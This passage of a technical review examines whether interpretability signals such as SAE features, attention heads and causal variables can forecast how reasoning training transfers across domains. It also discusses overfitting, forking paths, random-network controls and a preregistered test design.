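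Galichin and colleagues examined the 200 highest-scoring of 65,536 features and judged by hand that 46 represented uncertainty, exploration or reflection. Amplifying the best one raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more problems out of 30. They had first tried all 46 on MATH-500 and continued mainly with the nine that did best, so some of the improvement on MATH-500 is probably luck. They compared amplifying these features with no amplification, but not with amplifying random features.

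Ma and colleagues included the same SAE when they tested whether a few inserted words can activate supposed reasoning features. The inserted words made 77 or 59 of the SAE's top 100 features more active, depending on the source of the reasoning text. They selected features by a different method from ReasonScore, so this isn't a direct test of the 46 features.

Ma and colleagues took features that passed the insertion test, from all the models in their main experiments, and had Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples. Gemini wrote text that activated the feature but contained no reasoning, and reworded real reasoning so that the feature no longer activated. Some features responded to openings such as "Let's break down". None of the 248 features they examined this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

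They also offer a reason why SAEs would favour words. An SAE's sparsity penalty is smaller when one feature explains a lot than when many features each explain a little. Suppose a word like "wait" has a strength of 1 in one direction, while the reasoning itself has a strength of 0.1 in each of 100 directions, so that both have the same length. If the directions are at right angles and the penalty weight λ is 0.4, the penalty reduces every strength by 0.2, stopping at zero. The SAE keeps the word at 0.8 and loses the reasoning.

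This argument and the experiments concern single features, and Ma and colleagues accept that many features together might represent reasoning. Their standard is also strict, because a feature could help check a calculation and still respond to "wait" in a recipe.

If zeroing features chosen from long mathematical solutions stops a model from writing "wait" and checking its work, its scores may fall in both mathematics and engineering. This would suggest that the model checks its work in both domains, but not that it solves their problems in the same way. Shi and colleagues' features are probably less exposed to this problem because they come from the final token of multiple-choice questions rather than from the words of long solutions.

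### Turning ablation into a forecast

To make a forecast from these methods, a researcher could choose the features using mathematics and a few held-out tasks, then fix the list, the layer and the strength of the intervention. For every other task *j*, the forecast would be the effect of amplifying the fixed features *F* in the base model, minus the average effect of amplifying matched random sets *R*:

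$$P_j = \Delta S_j(F) - \overline{\Delta S_j(R)}$$

The researcher would measure both changes on a sample drawn from all the task's questions, including those the base model already gets right, so that *P* could be negative. The tasks with the highest *P* should gain the most from training.

Ablation can forecast transfer before training only if the features already exist in the base model and still matter after training, and the evidence for this is mixed. Li and colleagues identified neurons in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, then amplified the same neurons in a related model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. That model's MATH-500 accuracy rose from 60.6% to 63.8%, though this experiment also lacked a random control. Galichin and colleagues found none of their 46 features in the base model's SAE. When they retrained that SAE on reasoning text, still using the base model, only 4% of the features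 appeared. A researcher could instead take the features from an earlier RL run on the same base model, but the forecast would then need to be more accurate than one based on that run's gains alone.

A forecast made before evaluation could instead zero the features in the trained model. This would require some questions with known answers, which could also be used to score the model directly. With 50 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about seven points, so an internal forecast might still be more accurate than this small test, but the two would have to be compared. The forecast would also have to remain accurate when ablation affects unfamiliar inputs differently.

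The number of tasks matters as much as the method. With only LogiQA and PIQA held out, a random guess would rank them correctly half the time. Shi and colleagues could use their data better by choosing features on six of their seven tests, forecasting the result on the seventh, and repeating this for each test. It would be better still to use twenty or more tasks in several formats, including some that RL tends to harm, such as following instructions.

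To predict losses, the researcher would also need features from the questions that RL made the model get wrong. Zeroing those features in the trained model should restore some of the lost answers, and the forecast would combine the predicted gains and losses. Qwen2.5-7B's result on CommonsenseQA would be a good test case because its score fell slightly, while the published ablation suggests only a benefit.

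## Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones

Interpretability researchers have had more success with an easier kind of prediction. They study how a model works on familiar inputs after its training has finished, then predict what it will do on inputs unlike its training data.

Test scores on familiar inputs can't establish whether a reasoning skill will transfer to unfamiliar ones. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) points out that infinitely many rules can fit the same training data equally well but differ outside it. Two models with perfect scores may therefore have learned different rules, and the difference might be visible in their internals.

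### Two rules for brackets

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li and colleagues created this situation deliberately. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fit the training data:

- **Counting.** The string has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
- **Nesting.** The counts are equal, and closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point from left to right.

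Every training string satisfied both rules, like "(())", or neither, like "((()". The new strings satisfied only the counting rule, like "())(", whose third bracket closes nothing. A model that follows the nesting rule rejects all the new strings, while one that follows the counting rule accepts them.

The models had one to three layers and different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. All of them labelled at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, but their labels for new strings varied widely. Eighteen one-layer models classified new strings by the first bracket alone. They can't have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, because it would have mislabelled many of them. Models that differed only in their random starting parameters or the order of their training data could differ by more than 90 percentage points in the share of new strings they rejected.

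To predict which rule a model would follow, Li and colleagues looked at its attention heads on familiar strings. They measured how much attention each head paid to every bracket from the end of the string, where the model gives its answer. Some heads separated the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones, called violations, from all the others. If *a*<sub>j</sub> is the attention to position *j*, and *o*<sub>j</sub> and *c*<sub>j</sub> count the opening and closing brackets so far, a head favours violations when some threshold *t* satisfies

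$$a_j \ge t \iff o_j < c_j$$

In "())(", only the third position is a violation. A head that gives the four brackets attention of 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1 passes at a threshold of 0.5. A head can instead favour the positions that aren't violations. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if it did either on at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds of position.

Models with a hierarchical head were expected to follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the new strings. Of the models in this group that rejected more than half, 68% had a hierarchical head.

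Li and colleagues also compared the predictors on models they hadn't used to fit them. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Information used | Random held-out models | Models with an unseen depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
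| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings were the best predictor when the held-out models used familiar settings, but they were almost useless for a new combination of settings. The internal predictors kept some of their accuracy on the new combination. They declined partly because the test was harder. The random samples had included one-layer models, which are easy to predict because they never have hierarchical heads and never learn the nesting rule.

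The general statistics include the largest attention weight and the attention near the end of the string. They do not measure nesting, yet they gave slightly better predictions than the hierarchical heads, so an accurate forecast in this experiment did not require knowing what a head tracks. However, a predictor based on general statistics must be trained on models whose behaviour on new strings is already known. Forecasting from the hierarchical heads does not require this training, so a researcher could do it for the first model of its kind.

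### English questions

The second experiment used 79 language models with about 19 million parameters each, which differed almost only in their random seeds. They learned to turn statements into questions by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. In the familiar sentences, the first auxiliary always belonged to the main clause, so moving the first auxiliary and moving the main clause's auxiliary gave the same question. The two rules give different questions for a new sentence such as "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the first rule moves "doesn't" and the second moves "does".

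Li and colleagues looked for heads in the first three layers that put more than 20% of their attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Whether a model had such a head predicted whether it would move the main auxiliary, with an AUROC of 0.76 on held-out models. All the models had the same training settings, so those settings couldn't have predicted the differences.

Whether a model has these heads predicts its choice only modestly better than assuming every model makes the most common choice. The heads appeared in 59 of the 79 models, and 76% of those 59 mostly chose the main auxiliary. The published figures imply that about 53 of all 79 did. Predicting the main auxiliary every time would therefore have been right for 67% of models, compared with 72% for the forecast based on heads.

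### Heads that work against the rule they predict

Li and colleagues then tested whether the hierarchical heads cause the bracket models to follow the nesting rule. They forced every head to spread its attention evenly over the string. If the heads implement the rule, evenly spread attention should make the models accept more of the new strings.

The result depended on the type of head. Violation-detecting heads consistently attend to violations, and models with these heads did accept more new strings after the ablation. Sign-matching heads attend to violations only if the string ends with too many closing brackets, and otherwise attend to the other positions. Models with these heads rejected more new strings after the ablation, so the heads' attention had made the models less likely to follow the nesting rule. The two types were about equally good signs that a model followed the rule. Ablating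 one head at a time gave the same pattern, with smaller effects.

For this result, Li and colleagues classified the heads by their behaviour on the new strings. A forecaster has to classify them by their behaviour on familiar strings, and when the heads were classified that way, ablating either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. The two classifications differ partly because a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on new ones. A good predictor can therefore oppose the behaviour it predicts, but the heads a forecaster could identify generally seemed to support that behaviour.

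Ablating attention also affected familiar and new strings very differently. It lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on the two kinds of string had a correlation of just 0.24. The correlation may be weak partly because the effects on familiar strings varied so little. Still, a researcher who ablated it only on familiar strings would have concluded that attention hardly mattered. Applying the criterion of shared damage across domains therefore requires a separate ablation in each domain.

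In the English models, ablating the predictive heads changed accuracy on new sentences by less than one point and left accuracy on familiar sentences unchanged. Li and colleagues therefore treat the reversal in the bracket models as proof that such cases exist, not as a general result.

### Checking known causes on new inputs

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) start instead from features they know to be causes. They use these to predict whether a particular answer from Llama-3-8B-Instruct is correct after a change to the prompt that shouldn't affect the task.

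For each task, they start with an intermediate variable that the model is thought to compute, such as the country when the question names a city. They then search for the directions in the activations that carry this variable. If the rows of *Q* are those directions, they can copy the variable from a source prompt into a base prompt:

$$h_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^{\top}Q)\,h_{\text{base}} + Q^{\top}Q\,h_{\text{source}}$$

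Copying the country from a prompt about Paris into one about Tokyo should make the model answer "France". The search adjusts *Q* until such swaps work as often as possible.

Huang and colleagues use the variable in two ways. Counterfactual simulation copies its value from the new prompt into *k* familiar prompts that the model answers correctly, and records how often the result is the expected answer:

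$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[\text{answer}_i = \text{expected}_i]$$

Suppose the model outputs "France" when prompted for the country Lyon is in. If copying the country from that prompt into ten familiar prompts makes the model output "France" on nine of them, the score is 0.9. A low score suggests that the model didn't reach its answer in the usual way, so the answer is more likely to be wrong.

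Value probing takes less compute. It trains a linear classifier to recognise the variable's possible values on familiar prompts, then uses the classifier's confidence on the new prompt as the score. An activation that falls between two values scores low.

The table compares these methods with the model's confidence in its own answer and with probes that predict correctness from activations chosen without regard to their causal role. It gives the AUROC for one changed prompt per task, using the best version of each baseline. Half of the answers in each test were correct.

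| Task and change | Confidence | Non-causal probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? (new currency symbol) | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Which name isn't repeated? (Chinese names) | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Which country is a city in? (new examples) | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| MMLU (a distracting option) | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
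| Avoid discussing Harry Potter (new wording) | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten settings Huang and colleagues tried. Its lead was generally larger on the first three tasks than on MMLU and the Harry Potter task, where researchers only partly understand the mechanism. MMLU's questions cover subjects from law to algebra, so the variable used there is just the position of the chosen option.

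Counterfactual simulation, which predicts from causes, had an advantage over probing mainly when the prompts changed. On the original price prompts, a probe on the last token had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.91 for the simulation. With a new currency symbol, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.63 and the simulation's only to 0.86.

Counterfactual simulation differs from the probes in both method and features, so a fairer comparison applies the same kind of probe to the causal variable and to the last token. This comparison is not possible for MMLU and the Harry Potter task, where the causal variable is located at the last token. Across the six changed settings of the other three tasks, the average AUROC is 0.81 for the causal variable and 0.70 for the last token, so the causal location seems to help.

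A representation can strongly affect a model's answer and still predict poorly whether that answer is correct. Huang and colleagues found this with some early-layer representations. They suggest that the model computes these representations easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

Their method also needs more information than Li and colleagues' forecasts. It uses the model's activations on the new prompt, and counterfactual simulation also uses the model's answer. The method is therefore useful for checking unmarked answers, but it can't predict behaviour on prompts that nobody has collected yet.

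### Using the same circuit throughout a task

In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) proposes that a model generalises better if it uses a consistent circuit for different versions of a task. To measure consistency, Sun scores each edge's importance on a subtask *s* by the effect of ablating it, and writes the list of scores as *c*<sub>s</sub>.

A partition *S* divides the task into subtasks, for example by the length of the numbers in an addition. A model is ε-circuit stable if the average rank correlation between the edge importances of two random subtasks exceeds ε even for the least favourable partition:

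$$\inf_{S}\ \mathbb{E}_{s,s' \sim S}\left[\rho(c_s, c_{s'})\right] > \varepsilon$$

Sun divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand and estimated the circuits of Gemma-2-2B with a version of edge attribution patching. Sums with a longer first number used noticeably different circuits from sums with a longer second number. Swapping the two lengths also changed accuracy, in some cases by more than 20%. A model that had fully learned that *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a* shouldn't show such a difference.

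A forecaster has to understand the task to know whether a change of circuit is a bad sign. Adding brackets to a logical expression that contains only "not" leaves its value unchanged, but Microsoft's phi-1.5 used different circuits for expressions with brackets, and its accuracy fell by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and", brackets can change the value, so a good model should treat bracketed expressions differently.

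Sun's results are closer to an explanation than a forecast, because the circuits come from the same subtasks on which Sun measures accuracy. Each experiment also covers only one or two models.

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, test a similar idea on 48 image classifiers. They trained the classifiers on three of four styles of picture (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and held out the fourth. If *S*<sub>ij</sub> is the similarity between the circuit for class *i* in one style and the circuit for class *j* in another, their score for *n* classes is

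$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i S_{ii} - \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} S_{ij}$$

A model scores highly if it uses similar circuits to recognise dogs in photographs and in cartoons, but different circuits for dogs and horses. Accuracy on the held-out style had a rank correlation of 0.88 with this score and 0.73 with accuracy on validation images from the training styles.

Banerjee and colleagues also prove that the ranking becomes correct with enough training styles, but the proof assumes that more accurate models have higher scores, which is the relationship in question. With only one training style, the correlation was between about 0.39 and 0.52. This is a concern for reasoning because a developer may train on mathematics alone.

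### Whether a predictor must also be a cause

Li and colleagues argue that a good forecast doesn't have to identify a cause. Their position is a form of instrumentalism, the view that science should aim to predict observations rather than uncover what is really there. They point out that geneticists have linked red hair to painkiller tolerance through correlations alone, and that causal experiments can also mislead. For example, editing a single gene with CRISPR can activate a tumour suppressor and so favour cells in which that suppressor is defective. In the English models, the heads gave some indication of which auxiliary a model would move, even though ablating them changed almost nothing.

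The other side worries that predictors may fail when the models or inputs change. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, note that activations may predict a refusal only because something earlier in the network affects both. Such a predictor works while that shared cause affects both, but can fail without warning when it no longer does. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) gives the reason for expecting causal relationships to be more stable. A reviewer's opinion influences the text of a review in every domain, whereas an incidental association can differ between books and films. Huang and colleagues' price task fits this expectation, since the probe lost much more accuracy than the causal method when the currency changed.

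The two groups tested different kinds of change, so their results don't conflict. Li and colleagues compared many models on one set of new inputs, while Huang and colleagues studied how a single model behaved across many inputs. A cause of behaviour that still holds on new prompts in Llama may not exist in Gemma. Similarly, an indicator that predicts behaviour across 270 similar models may fail in a model with a different architecture.

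An ablation also doesn't guarantee that a cause will still operate on other prompts. Joshi and colleagues stress that it supports a claim only about the prompts tested, and the bracket models show how different the effect can be on others. Knowing some of the causes may not be enough either. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that an incomplete set of stable causal mechanisms isn't enough for predictions that hold in every domain.

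Prediction can also help identify a cause. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data includes doctors, all of them male, and no other men. A neuron that makes the model choose a masculine word might represent "doctor" or "male". Ablation on that data can't distinguish these interpretations, but they lead to different predictions about a female doctor.

A direct test would compare a correlational score with a causal one on the same new population of models. Li and colleagues have published their bracket models, so another group could use familiar strings to calculate both scores for each model. The first would record whether the model has a hierarchical head. The second would measure how much ablating that head changes the model's confidence, because ablation barely changes accuracy. The group would fix both scoring rules, then apply them to new models it trains with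 a different architecture or with a penalty that discourages sign-matching heads.

If the first score fell to chance and the second still predicted the rule, that would favour the causal standard. If the first held up at least as well, requiring a cause would not have improved prediction. Models on which the two scores disagree would be the most informative. Researchers could run a similar test on the SAE-based score, which selects features without checking whether they have any causal effect, by comparing it across several model families with a version limited to features whose ablation makes the model worse at mathematics.

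### From a finished model to a training run

Li and colleagues predict which of two known rules a finished model will follow, but nobody has a comparable pair of rules for a subject as mixed as engineering. None of these studies predicts how much a training run will improve a model's performance in a new domain.

Huang and colleagues' method comes closer to measuring transfer gain. A researcher could use it to estimate the share of correct answers on unmarked engineering questions for the base model and the trained one, then subtract the first estimate from the second. But AUROC measures only how well a method ranks answers. A method could rank them perfectly and still misjudge the share of correct ones by ten points, which is more than most of the gains the researcher would be trying to measure. Training might also move the causal variable, so the researcher would have to locate it again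 in the trained model.

The random seed may also limit forecasts made before training. Bracket models trained on the same data with the same settings could learn different rules depending on the seed. If reasoning training is similarly sensitive, a forecast that ignores the seed could give only the odds of each outcome, even with a complete understanding of the base model. Duan's results suggest that it may be, because much of the variation in a single run's gains was specific to that run.

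## Explanation after the fact and how to rule it out

Transfer depends on the model, the training data and sometimes the random seed, and a single layer can have tens of thousands of features. Once researchers know which scores rose and which fell, they can usually find something inside the model that fits the pattern. They can then mistake the fit for a prediction.

Researchers can end up explaining a result after the fact in several ways. They can pick features from the successes they want to explain, as Shi and colleagues did by starting from questions that the RL model had newly got right. They can pick domains by outcome, as Zhang and colleagues did by using the subjects with the largest and smallest changes. They can also try many layers and cut-offs and report the best combination.

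Researchers can also explain a result after the fact with a finding that could have explained the opposite result. Suppose mathematics and engineering share a circuit. If engineering improves after training on mathematics, a researcher can say the circuit carries a common skill. If engineering gets worse, the researcher can say the training disrupted a circuit that engineering needed. A researcher who would accept either explanation has not predicted whether training on mathematics will help engineering.

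### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers say that a hypothesis accommodates data if someone designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without having been designed to. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, explains why this distinction matters more than whether the data or the hypothesis came first. Astronomers knew about the drift in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein proposed general relativity, but many people still say the theory predicted the drift, because Einstein seemingly didn't use it to build the theory. Similarly, a researcher could make a fair forecast of the LIMO results today, years after the training, as long as the forecast didn't depend on them. That independence is hard to show, because a researcher who has seen the results may be influenced by them without noticing.

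Philosophers have long disagreed about whether data support a theory more when the theory predicted them than when it was built to fit them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell argued in the nineteenth century that a theory can't predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill thought such successes impressed only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes later called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought a theory's support comes from its fit with the data and from whatever independent reasons led someone to propose it, so a mere guess gains no support from being made before the data were known.

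John Worrall, in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, also denies that the order of theory and evidence matters. For him, what matters is whether the theory needed the data to set a free parameter. Physicists can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the bright and dark bands it makes after passing through two slits. The bands support that wavelength only if other evidence supports the wave theory. Similarly, if a researcher uses eight transfer gains to decide that a score works best at layer 25, those gains support the choice of layer only if other evidence indicates that the score works at all.

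This reply is right that accommodation isn't always a fault. The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives the example of calculating a class's average test score from the students' scores. The stated average comes entirely from those scores, yet it could hardly fit them if it were false.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. Measurements contain noise, so a theory that fits them too closely has probably fitted some of the noise and will do worse on new data.

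They imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny builds her theory from the first part and predicts the rest, while Annie sees everything before building hers. If the two theories are the same, or if we can compare them directly for fit and simplicity, their history adds nothing. One way to compare them is the Akaike information criterion. In the form that Hitchcock and Sober use, it estimates how well a model will predict new data:

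$$\log \Pr(\text{data} \mid \text{best-fitting version}) - k$$

Here *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose a transfer score with no adjustable parameters gives the observed gains a log-probability of −20, and a version with three adjustable weights raises this to −18. The criterion is −20 for the first version and −18 − 3 = −21 for the second, so the simpler version should predict better even though it fits worse.

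If we don't know how the scientists built their theories, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit. Readers of interpretability papers often don't know how a formula was built. It can look as if it has no adjustable parameters because the researchers chose the layer, the number of features and the cut-off before they wrote it down. Readers can't subtract *k*, the number of adjustable parameters, if nobody reported it. Registering a forecast before the results exist helps because researchers can't fit the forecast to noise in those results.

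### What 36 attempts can do

A hypothetical example shows how easily the best of many attempts can look impressive. A researcher has transfer gains for eight domains and a score calculated from the base model's features. The score is useless, but by chance it will still have a correlation above 0.707 with the gains about 2.5% of the time. The researcher tries it at four layers, with three numbers of features and three ways of measuring activity, which makes 36 variants. If the variants are independent, the chance that at least one exceeds 0.707 is

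$$1 - 0.975^{36} \approx 0.60$$

The chance is higher still if the researcher would also accept a strong negative correlation and explain it as interference.

| Independent variants tried | At least one above 0.707 | At least one above 0.707 or below −0.707 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 5% |
| 10 | 22% | 40% |
| 36 | 60% | 84% |

Real variants are correlated, because neighbouring layers hold similar information and the top 100 features include the top 50. The true chance is therefore lower than 60%. If the 36 variants behaved like ten independent ones, the chance would be 22%, still about nine times that for a single attempt.

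Running only one analysis doesn't remove the problem. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes the "garden of forking paths", the argument that a test can be invalid even if the researcher ran no others, because the data influenced which test to run. A researcher might notice that engineering fell furthest, choose a layer with clear engineering features, and calculate one correlation. If law had fallen furthest, the researcher would have chosen a different layer.

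One remedy is a multiverse analysis, which runs every defensible version of an analysis and reports all the results. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) applies this to a published study. Nine decisions about method gave 3,072 possible analyses, and only six reproduced the original findings.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) does the same for circuits, with 7,561 versions of an analysis. With circuit size held fixed, 27% of pairs of versions differed on which band of layers mattered most. For random circuits of the same size, 38% of pairs differed, so the real circuits did reflect something about the model. But a researcher who wanted to conclude that late layers mattered most would have had a fair chance of finding an analysis that supported it.

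The random seed used to train an SAE is another choice, though researchers may not count it as one, and changing it changes many of the SAE's features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that large SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared just 30% of their features across seeds. A researcher could retrain an SAE with new seeds until a transfer score worked, then describe the result as a single analysis.

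A result deserves less suspicion if it holds across many variants. If 30 of the 36 variants had correlations above 0.7, picking the best one could hardly explain the result. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence of this kind, since their score also worked at two other layers. But variants that use the same eight domains can all succeed for the same bad reason, such as giving a high score to one domain with an extreme change.

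To allow for the overlap between variants, the researcher can shuffle the eight gains among the domains, recalculate all 36 correlations and record the highest. Repeating this a thousand times shows how high the best correlation tends to be by chance. If the highest real correlation exceeds 95% of the highest correlations from the shuffles, trying 36 variants doesn't explain it. This check can't correct for domains chosen for their results or for variants that the researcher tried and forgot.

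### Networks with nothing to explain

Counting variants doesn't help if the method would find a pattern in anything. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the brain that seemed to respond to the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

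*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with BERT, an older language model, with all its parameters set at random. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and looked at the main directions in which its activations varied. Several directions had a nominally significant correlation with whether a review was positive. Although the network had learned nothing, a simple probe trained on its activations also predicted sentiment better than chance.

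A standard correction for multiple tests would remove those correlations. A harder problem is an effect that is well above chance but no larger than it is in a random network. This can happen because a random network still passes on information about the words it receives, which a probe can learn from.

SAEs have this problem too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random parameters. They had a language model describe each feature, then tested how well the description predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random networks.

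Features in random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, while features in trained networks became less token-specific in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract things. The SAEs therefore found something extra in trained models, but the usual quality score didn't reflect it.

This gives a useful control for forecasts of transfer. An SAE trained on a randomised Qwent might well have features for digits and equals signs, which would be active on engineering questions and mostly inactive on law. A crude label for whether a subject involves much calculation already matched the Qwen and Gemma results about as well as one version of the SAE-based score. If the score still predicts transfer when computed from the randomised model, it is measuring the text of the questions and is little evidence of what Qwen learned.

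A second control keeps the trained model but trains only part of the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed some parts of an SAE at or near random values and trained the rest. These restricted SAEs scored about as well as ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), finding known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and targeted edits to the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

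They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variance in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth recovered 43%. All four found mainly the most common features. A skill that matters in only a few domains might therefore be missing from the list of features a forecaster works with.

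Some controls take very little compute because a researcher can shuffle the labels or rotate the activations in a random direction without retraining the model. The smallest p-value that *B* random versions can give is 1/(*B* + 1), so twenty versions can give a p-value below 0.05.

Controls can rule out a spurious explanation but can't always identify the right one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that several incompatible explanations often fit a network's activations equally well. It recommends reporting all of them and designing interventions to distinguish between them. Two explanations of the LIMO results might both fit the fourteen subjects but imply different results for a fifteenth. Comparing each explanation's forecast with the actual result for the fifteenth would then be a good way to choose between them.

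### What a claim has to commit to

Lee and colleagues want interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible as well as predictive. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong, and reproducible if the method finds the same mechanism in repeated runs and after small changes to the input. They consider probes reproducible, but not SAEs.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* also asks researchers who predict failures from the geometry of a model's representations to commit to one quantity, such as the angle between two groups of directions, before seeing the results. Different quantities predict different failures, so a researcher who hasn't chosen one can always find one that fits. The paper is a position paper and doesn't set numerical thresholds or describe a particular experiment. A full test for transfer could go as follows.

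1. Fix the predictor. The researchers publish the formula, the layer, the number of features, the SAE with its seed, and the code, all with a public timestamp. They do any tuning on other models. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), the researchers recorded six predictions for each model, with a numerical pass mark for each, before computing any result on the held-out data. The data then had one chance to meet each mark.

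2. Choose the base models and training runs by a rule that can't depend on the results. The surest way is to name models that don't exist yet. The team behind *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered its protocol on 25 March 2026, along with a rule for which future models would count, and later tested the six eligible models that appeared. A transfer test could take the next four open models of about seven billion parameters from named developers. The researchers would train each one on mathematics and separately on programming, with five seeds for each, and count every run. Two source domains are necessary because a score might otherwise succeed by identifying subjects that suffer after any training.

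3. Choose about thirty held-out domains. Earlier runs on other models can suggest which will gain, lose or stay flat after training on mathematics, for example programming, instruction-following and medical exams respectively. The list should contain about ten of each, and nobody may drop a domain after seeing its result. With thirty domains, a useless score has a 2.5% chance of a correlation above 0.36, so a correlation of 0.7 would be much harder to get by luck.

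4. Register a sign, a size and an interval for every domain. A forecast might say that engineering will fall by six points, with an 80% interval from −10 to −2. For flat domains, it should say that the change will be within two points of zero, because the sign of a tiny change is mostly noise. About 24 of the thirty 80% intervals should contain the true result. If all thirty do, the intervals are probably too wide.

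5. Run the training and the evaluation. Someone other than the forecaster should do the scoring. Dellsén points out that accommodation has one advantage over prediction, which is that a scientist who fits a theory to existing data has no reason to alter the data. A forecaster whose prediction is already public does have a reason, and the marking of long answers leaves room for small favours.

6. Compare the forecast with its rivals, the noise ceiling and the random controls. The researchers should register the rivals in advance as well, since they could otherwise make their own method look good by choosing weak ones. They also need a numerical pass mark, such as a squared error at least 10% below that of the best rival on three of the four base models.

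7. Publish every result, including the failures. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) lists fourteen predictions with the confidence the researchers had in each beforehand. Seven held, four failed and three had mixed results. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) also has a category for predictions that its researchers couldn't score because a measurement or intervention hadn't worked. They never count those as passes or failures.

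### A similar test in biology

Shoeibi and Yousefi (2026) used much of this design in *Can We Trust In-Distribution Success?* to test predictions from the internals of Geneformer, a model trained on the gene activity of cells. They wanted to predict how strongly CRISPRi, a gene-silencing method, had affected its target gene, first in one set of experiments and then in two others.

Before looking at the two new sets, they required the model's representation to predict results for unfamiliar genes in the original experiments better than random vectors of the same dimension did. It explained 15.0% of the variance, while the random vectors did worse than guessing the average. But on the new experiments, its predictions had rank correlations of −0.14 and −0.27 with the results, both lower than the random vectors achieved.

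The gate makes this failure informative, because a poor result on new experiments would have revealed nothing about transfer if the representation had been useless from the start. A test of reasoning transfer could use two gates. First, training on mathematics must raise the mathematics score, since otherwise there is no gain to transfer. Second, repeated runs must give similar enough results for a good forecast to succeed. The researchers would mark any model that failed either gate as unscoreable.

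Shoeibi and Yousefi also found a simple rival predictor, the number of cells measured. In the original experiments, it explained 43% of the variance by itself, compared with 26% for four measures of how strongly the cells had responded. Adding those measures to the cell count improved the prediction by only 0.17 percentage points. In a transfer test, the base model's score or the answer format could be a similar rival to measures of the model's internals.

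The new datasets also came with an outcome that measured something different from the original one, so the researchers rebuilt the outcome from the raw data. They called the study preregistered, but they had locked the plan internally rather than in a public registry, so outsiders have to rely partly on the researchers' own records of what they decided and when.

### Cost and what the result would mean

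The test would take fairly little compute for SFT. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one data-centre GPU to train each SAE. Training three SAEs for each of four base models, plus one for a randomised version of each model, would take 192 GPU-hours. Fine-tuning runs like those of Luo, Long and colleagues take about three GPU-hours each, so forty would take 120 GPU-hours. If each test takes half a GPU-hour, scoring the forty trained models and four base models on thirty tests would take 660 GPU-hours.

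The total is just under 1,000 GPU-hours, or about $2,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. RL would cost more because the model has to write its own attempts. Forty RL runs at an assumed 200 GPU-hours each would add about $16,000. The researchers' time would probably cost more than the computing in either case.

If the forecast passed, it would show that these models' internals contain information about transfer that the rival forecasts miss, at least for this kind of training. It would not show that the chosen features cause the transfer. If the same forecast made from randomised models did just as well, the information would be in the questions and not in anything the models had learned.

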